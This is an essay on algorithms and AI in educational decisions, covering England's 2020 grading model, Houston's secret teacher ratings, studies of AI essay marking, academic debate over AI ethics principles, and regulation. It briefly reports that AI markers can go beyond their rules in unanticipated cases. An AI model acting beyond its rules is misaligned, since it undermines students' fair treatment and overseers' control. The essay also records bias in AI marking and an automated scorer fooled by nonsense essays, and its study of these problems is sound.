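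If an app repeatedly rates a child as slightly too weak for fractions, after a year it has in effect put her in a lower set without anyone deciding to. Few people would want a teacher to approve every subtraction problem, but because these small choices add up, a teacher needs to check now and then where the exercises are leading.

Decisions about admission, progression and qualifications need much stronger safeguards, because they are hard to reverse and other institutions rely on them. In the best-known failure, a calculation determined students' grades in England in 2020. A similar dispute in Houston, Texas, concerned teachers' jobs.

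### England's examination grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of Covid-19. Universities still needed A-level grades, which they use to admit most school leavers. The education secretary told Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Exam boards asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would probably have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

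For most A-level classes, Ofqual's model then worked in three steps:

1. It took the school's results in that subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous students had.
3. It handed out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school has 20 chemistry students, and the first two steps produce two A*s, five As, eight Bs and five Cs. The student ranked eighth gets a B because the seven higher grades go to the students ranked above her. She gets a B even if her teacher gave her an A and she is a far better chemist than last year's eighth student.

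The model could not do this reliably with very small groups, so teachers' grades stood for groups of about five students or fewer and had some influence for groups of up to about fifteen. Teachers' grades were generous on average, and private schools have more small classes, so private schools benefited more often.

When students received their results on 13 August, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than their teachers had submitted. Most of these were one grade lower, but 3.5% of all grades were lower by two or more. Students protested outside the Department for Education. Four days later the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades, and students received their teachers' grade unless the model's was higher.

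The chemistry student would still have got her B if clerks had followed the model's three steps by hand, so the model's lack of consciousness was not the problem. Teachers and exam board staff were also involved, which Ofqual cited in denying that the model made automated decisions at all. Their involvement did not help her, because nobody who knew her work had the power to say that the school deserved a sixth A.

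Inferring students' grades from their school's past results was a more serious fault. Those results are fair evidence about how its students will do as a group, but poor evidence about which of them is exceptional. The model's designers had a real problem to solve, since accepting every teacher's grade would raise the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter to about 38%. They solved it for the country as a whole at the expense of individual students, which followed from the minister's target.

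The lack of an effective appeal made this worse. Students could not appeal for themselves, and a school could question the data but not its own teachers' ranking. Re-marking was impossible because the exams had never taken place. Secrecy mattered less, though Ofqual published its technical account of the method only on results day, too late for students to object before it was used.

Later that month the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Blaming the algorithm comes close to agency laundering, because the model had done what ministers and officials wanted.

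### Houston's teacher ratings

Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a value-added model from the software company SAS. It predicts pupils' scores on this year's tests from their earlier results and those of other pupils, then attributes the difference between their predicted and actual scores to their teacher. If a class was predicted to gain 10 points and gains 7, the teacher is about 3 points below expectation, before the model adjusts for chance.

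The district used low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. Correcting one teacher's score was also difficult, because each score depended on comparisons with other teachers. The district told teachers that recalculating one score would change the others.

Several teachers and their union sued in 2014. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, rejected most of their claims before trial, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. He answered that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. But he allowed the claim about fair procedure to proceed, because teachers who might lose their jobs had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. He added that the remedy would be to overturn the policy,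 not to make SAS reveal its secrets.

The parties settled that October, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores the teachers could not verify, and it paid $237,000 in legal fees.

The faults that mattered to the judge were secrecy and the lack of a real appeal, and a conscious decision-maker could have had the same faults. If the district had sent an inspector to watch each class, score the teacher in secret and refuse to explain the score, the teachers would have had the same complaint.

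The district's inference from test scores to teaching quality was also doubtful, although the teachers lost on that point. The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that most studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. A teacher whose pupils had a bad year at home could easily look like a bad teacher. Publishing the formula would have let her check the arithmetic, but she would have needed another way to challenge the district's conclusion.

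### How far programs agree with human markers

Marking essays is a better test of whether a decider must understand people, because the evidence is a piece of writing that somebody hoped a reader would follow. Researchers usually test a program by comparing its marks with a human's. The most common measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

D(observed) is the average squared difference between the two markers' scores for the same essay. D(chance) is the same average when one marker's scores are paired at random with the other's. Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones.

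Suppose two markers each score the same 100 essays out of five. They agree on 50, differ by one point on 40 and differ by two points on 10. The average squared difference, D(observed), is (40 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 0.8. If random pairing would give 3.2, kappa is 1 − 0.8/3.2 = 0.75. Perfect agreement gives 1. A program that gave every essay three out of five might match a teacher's mark on 40 of them, but its kappa would be 0 because shuffling its marks would change nothing.

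Human markers often disagree. On a set of American school essays released for a competition in 2012, agreement between pairs of human markers averaged about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. By 2016, researchers had trained programs on those essays that agreed with the human marks about as well as the markers agreed with each other. In England, Ofqual estimated in 2018 how often a student receives the grade that a senior examiner's marks would have produced. The probability was 0.96 in A-level mathematics but only 0.52 in combined English language and literature.

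General-purpose language models that have not been trained on marked answers to the particular question have had mixed results. Kathrin Seßler and colleagues (2025) compared five of them with 37 teachers on 20 essays by German pupils. Marks from the best model, OpenAI's o1, had a correlation of 0.74 with the teachers' overall marks. The models did better on language than on content and tended to mark generously. Correlation does not reflect generosity. If one marker gave every essay a point more than a colleague did, their marks would still correlate perfectly, but kappa would be lower.

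Jonas Flodén (2025) used the older ChatGPT 3.5 to mark 463 answers from three master's-level exams. It gave 30% of the exams the same final grade as the teachers did, another 45% a neighbouring grade, and the remaining quarter a grade at least two steps away. Flodén thought two teachers might well differ as much. In a 2024 study from the testing company ETS, GPT-4o gave scores about 0.9 points lower than the human markers did on a six-point scale, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students.

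These models are all out of date, and newer ones may do better. But the results range from generous to harsh marking, so a good result on one exam is weak evidence that AI will mark another well. Joanna Williamson's working paper for Ofqual, *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), concludes that the evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and that exam boards need evidence for each qualification.

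Even excellent agreement with examiners can be misleading. If a question asks for a single word, such as "oxygen", a mark is either accurate or inaccurate. For an essay, Williamson explains, several marks may be legitimate, and the principal examiner's mark is a reference point, not the only correct mark. A program could also match that mark for the wrong reasons. Good essays tend to be longer and use rarer words, so a program that rewarded length and vocabulary would agree with examiners until students noticed and wrote to suit it. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program that generated pompous, nonsensical essays, and commercial scoring programs gave them high marks.

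Williamson describes a similar weakness outside marking. Researchers trained an AI model to find routes through New York. It did this well without having built a valid map of the city's streets, but its performance dropped sharply when they added detours. An original essay can pose a similar problem for a machine that marks essays. Even a poor examiner can fall back on understanding the sentences when an essay makes an argument that the mark scheme doesn't cover.

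### Marks as measurements and marks as replies

Whether a machine may mark students' work depends on what the mark is for. Suppose an eighteen-year-old writes about the causes of the First World War in a national exam. An examiner who will never meet her gives the essay 17 out of 25, and she receives a grade with no comments. Universities use the mark to measure how good her work was, and they have no reason to care what the examiner felt while reading it. A program that measured the quality of essays more accurately would serve that purpose better.

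A teacher's comment on a student's practice essay can report the teacher's own reaction, such as "You nearly persuaded me that Russia was to blame, but then you dropped the argument." Software could write the same sentence, but it would be false if there was nobody to persuade. Software could truthfully write that many readers would find the argument persuasive until the last page. This might improve the student's next essay just as much, but she would be getting a prediction of how people might respond instead of a person's response.

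So a non-conscious system can in principle measure quality, but it cannot give a reader's reply if a reply requires an experience of reading. People can still disagree about what measuring an essay involves. Williamson denies that any current AI system exercises academic judgement, which she takes to be a cognitive activity that involves deliberation and is about other people's thinking. Her claim is about what present systems can do, and she does not base it on their lack of feeling. She accepts that a program can implement the judgement of human experts or produce marks that closely match theirs.

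Marking a multiple-choice question takes very little judgement, because experts have already chosen the correct answer for the key. With an extended essay, the marker has to weigh the argument, structure and evidence and choose the level that fits best. The Australian researcher Royce Sadler argued that markers often discover which criteria matter only as they read. Williamson cites a related view, from Jo-Anne Baird and Beth Black, that examiners award marks based on values acquired from their discipline and from teaching. On that view, someone has to decide whether a bold but careless essay is better than a dull, correct one, because more precise measurement cannot settle it.

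In *Good Education in an Age of Measurement* (2010), the philosopher Gert Biesta distinguishes three purposes of education: to qualify people to do things, to bring them into the traditions of a society, and to help them become subjects in their own right. These purposes can conflict, so a teacher has to judge what is desirable for a particular student. Evidence about which methods work cannot replace that judgment.

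Biesta's argument suggests that classroom marking is part of teaching. A teacher might praise a weak essay because the student has never risked an opinion before, and criticise a better one by a student who is coasting. To do this she has to know the students and want something for them beyond a score. If wanting requires experience, software cannot mark this way. But in a public exam, it would be a fault to judge students by different standards. A university cannot interpret a B that one examiner gave for courage and another gave for accuracy, and students who lost places to someone rewarded for courage would object. The argument from pedagogical judgement is therefore weaker for public exams, which award the certificates that matter most, than for classroom marking.

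Speed also matters in the classroom. A teacher who spends ten minutes on each of 120 essays needs 20 hours, and some students will get their work back after they have stopped thinking about it. Software can comment within the same lesson, in time for another draft. It can also apply the same standard to every essay if its scoring is stable. Older scoring programs always give the same answer the same mark, but Williamson notes that generative models sometimes do not, even with settings meant to prevent variation, and that their makers may update them without saying so. An exam board could later discover that it had used different models to mark scripts in the same week.

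Consistency is also less clearly good when the marker is wrong. A prejudiced examiner may harm a few hundred students, but a program with the same bias, marking the whole country's exams, would harm every student it was biased against. Williamson reports Paul Newton's observation that the public tolerates random errors in marking better than bias. Newton explains that exams are meant to replace nepotism and bribery as ways of distributing opportunities, and random errors do not favour anyone in particular. This may also help explain the anger in 2020, when the model's errors depended on which school a student had attended.

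An exam board could get some of the benefits by having people mark and using software to flag marks that look odd. Having software mark and people check saves more money but has the same weakness as other human reviews. Williamson warns that people may check less well than they mark, especially when most of what they see is right and they can skip the thinking that marking requires. If fewer people mark, fewer will learn to judge essays, and the boards will eventually need people with that skill to test the software.

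### Downes and his critics

A 2026 exchange in the *Journal of Open, Distance, and Digital Education* brought several of these disagreements together. In *On ethical AI principles*, Stephen Downes examines nine principles often proposed for AI in education, including fairness and accountability. He argues there is no consensus on them and that much of what people present as ethics is really a political position.

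The article grew out of a blog post in which Downes (2025) is blunter about machines. He would like AI systems to mark tests, because they are far less likely than people to favour their friends, discriminate against foreign names or "have a bad Monday". He also writes that a computer completely ignores the meaning people see in data, so he evidently thinks a fair marker need not understand what it marks.

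Researchers can test his claim about names, and Arcuschin and colleagues' admissions experiments, in which most models favoured women or minority applicants, are a reason not to assume it is true. Software may avoid a human examiner's day-to-day variation and still be consistently biased.

Downes also doubts that explanations and accountability belong on the list. He argues that people cannot fully explain one another's decisions either, and that few drivers can explain how an engine works. He adds that blame tends to fall on whoever is easiest to identify, while the rich and powerful escape it. This is a fair criticism of how institutions often behave. But it is a weak reason to stop asking who is responsible, because Houston's teachers would have been worse off if nobody had owed them an answer.

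In *On machine unintelligence and ethical principles*, Dagmar Monett (2026) rejects the description of AI as tools that can review, summarise, translate and compose. She argues that software that produces something like a review has not reviewed anything, because reviewers don't review texts by multiplying matrices. The same reasoning would rule out human reviewing, since reviewers don't review texts by deliberately firing neurons, yet their neurons fire whenever they review. A better reason would be that the software lacks some ability that reviewing requires. Monett also offers reasons of this kind, citing work on the limits of machine understanding and reasoning.

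She also argues that nobody can encode ethics in a machine, because ethical decisions depend on traditions, conflicting norms and the ability to take another person's perspective, and machines have no minds and cannot feel what others experience. This would rule out leaving a contested admissions decision to software. The argument is much less relevant to whether a program may check an answer for the word "oxygen", although people still have to decide whether to accept "oxigen".

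Monett is more persuasive on accountability, where her position does not depend on what machines can understand. She argues that programs cannot be held accountable, so the people who design them and make wrongful decisions with them must be. She thinks Downes looks only at users. She also replies that a person contesting a decision needs to know what led to it, such as whether her gender or address counted against her, but does not need to follow billions of calculations. The chemistry student could have learned that her school's record was the reason she did not get an A, but the Houston teachers could not find out even that much about their scores.

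Jon Dron and George (2026), in *A matter of principle*, argue that principles help people discuss hard cases even when they disagree about what each principle requires. They describe generative AI as a new kind of "ethical actor" that is not conscious and does not think as people do. They say it makes decisions with ethical effects, because its output is neither accidental nor the direct result of anyone's intention. They do not consider it a moral agent in the way a person is, and they hold its makers, vendors and users accountable for its decisions, rather than the AI itself.

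Dron and George compare generative AI to a pet dog. The owner must take reasonable precautions and is responsible if the dog bites, but dogs sometimes act on their own. The comparison fits a school less well than a software company, because an owner can train her dog or keep it on a lead, while a school often cannot inspect or adjust the system it has bought. That is a reason to place more of the responsibility on the vendor.

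Dron and George also object that Downes barely discusses education. Teachers have power over students and a duty of care, and schooling is meant to change who people become. If software wrongly labels a fourteen-year-old as likely to fail, her teachers may expect less of her, and she may come to expect less of herself. If the label is right, the school may have a duty to help her. In either case, someone at the school has to decide what to do with the prediction, and Dron and George are right that a general list of AI principles gives little guidance on that decision.

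### Current rules in England and the European Union

In September 2023, Ofqual told exam boards in England that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work (Ofqual, 2024). It said that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. Better software might remove the second objection but not the first. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, the rules define an assessor as a person who makes judgements about a student's attainment. As with the British and Californian laws on human review, a machine would therefore not qualify even if it were conscious.

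The ban does not cover software that applies a marking scheme fixed by human experts and cannot go beyond it, because Ofqual does not count such software as AI. Boards can also use AI to check human marking, and Ofqual supports research into this. In a January blog post, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

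The regulator's emphasis has since moved somewhat towards adoption. Ofqual reissued its policy on 16 July 2026, promising to enable safe innovation and growth. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* welcomed the new version and said that AI could already make assessment more consistent. Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, was more guarded that summer. He said that AI could cut costs and increase accuracy, but that AI markers make mistakes, reflect biases and can go beyond their rules in cases nobody anticipated (Dyson, 2026, *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

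Saying that AI must not be the "sole" marker leaves unclear how much a person must do. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports a dispute over advice from the exam boards' joint council, which lets teachers use chatbots to help mark coursework. The council says that AI must never be the sole or primary marker. Will Van Reyk of St Paul's School in London objects that teachers have had no training for this and that there is no evidence that general chatbots mark fairly. If a tired teacher pastes in 30 essays and copies out the suggested marks, a human has formally marked them. Williamson cites a legal argument that the AI is the real decision-maker whenever a person approves its output without scrutiny, which is similar to the European court's reasoning about credit scores.

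The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach and allows these systems under conditions. It classes four educational uses as high-risk:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can reach
- monitoring students for cheating in tests

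Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Schools will have to assign that oversight to people with suitable training and authority. If a high-risk system's output significantly affects a student, the student will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027. A separate ban on software that infers students' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

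The Act's second category could include an app that chooses a child's next exercise from her earlier answers. That seems strict for a decision that affects two minutes of her time, but it makes more sense if the app shapes a whole year's work. Systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk class, unless they profile people.

None of these rules requires a marker to be conscious. England's requirement of human judgement does not guarantee acceptable results either. In 2020, teachers used their judgement to rank every student, but the calculation that followed still produced results the public would not accept.

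### What students prefer

Ofqual's head wrote in Tes, a magazine for teachers, that students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their exams with expert judgement. When researchers have asked students, their answers have depended on which decision was being made.

For a paper published in 2020, Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues surveyed 304 students at a German university about admissions decisions. On average, the students rated an algorithm as fairer than a human selection committee, both in its procedure and in its results. They were judging a hypothetical system at a university that had already admitted them, and they answered before the English grades fiasco later in 2020.

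Students can find AI feedback as helpful as their teachers' feedback and still trust it less. Michael Henderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed almost 7,000 students at four Australian universities, about half of whom used generative AI for feedback on their work. Of those who had used it, 84% found AI feedback helpful, and 82% said the same of their teachers' feedback. But only about 60% considered the AI's feedback trustworthy, compared with about 90% for teachers. In a Swiss study of more than 450 students, Tanya Nazaretsky and colleagues (2024) found that students thought less of AI feedback once they knew it came from an AI, although the words were the same.

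Students who distrust a chatbot may expect it to make more mistakes than a person would, and a better chatbot could change their minds. Some also want a person to read their work. In May 2025 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a student at Southern New Hampshire University who got an A for an anthropology essay. In the comments on her essay, the student found her professor's exchange with ChatGPT, which included a request for some "really nice feedback". The professor told the student that she did read students' essays and used ChatGPT only as a guide. The student did not object to the grade, but she believed that nobody had read her essay.
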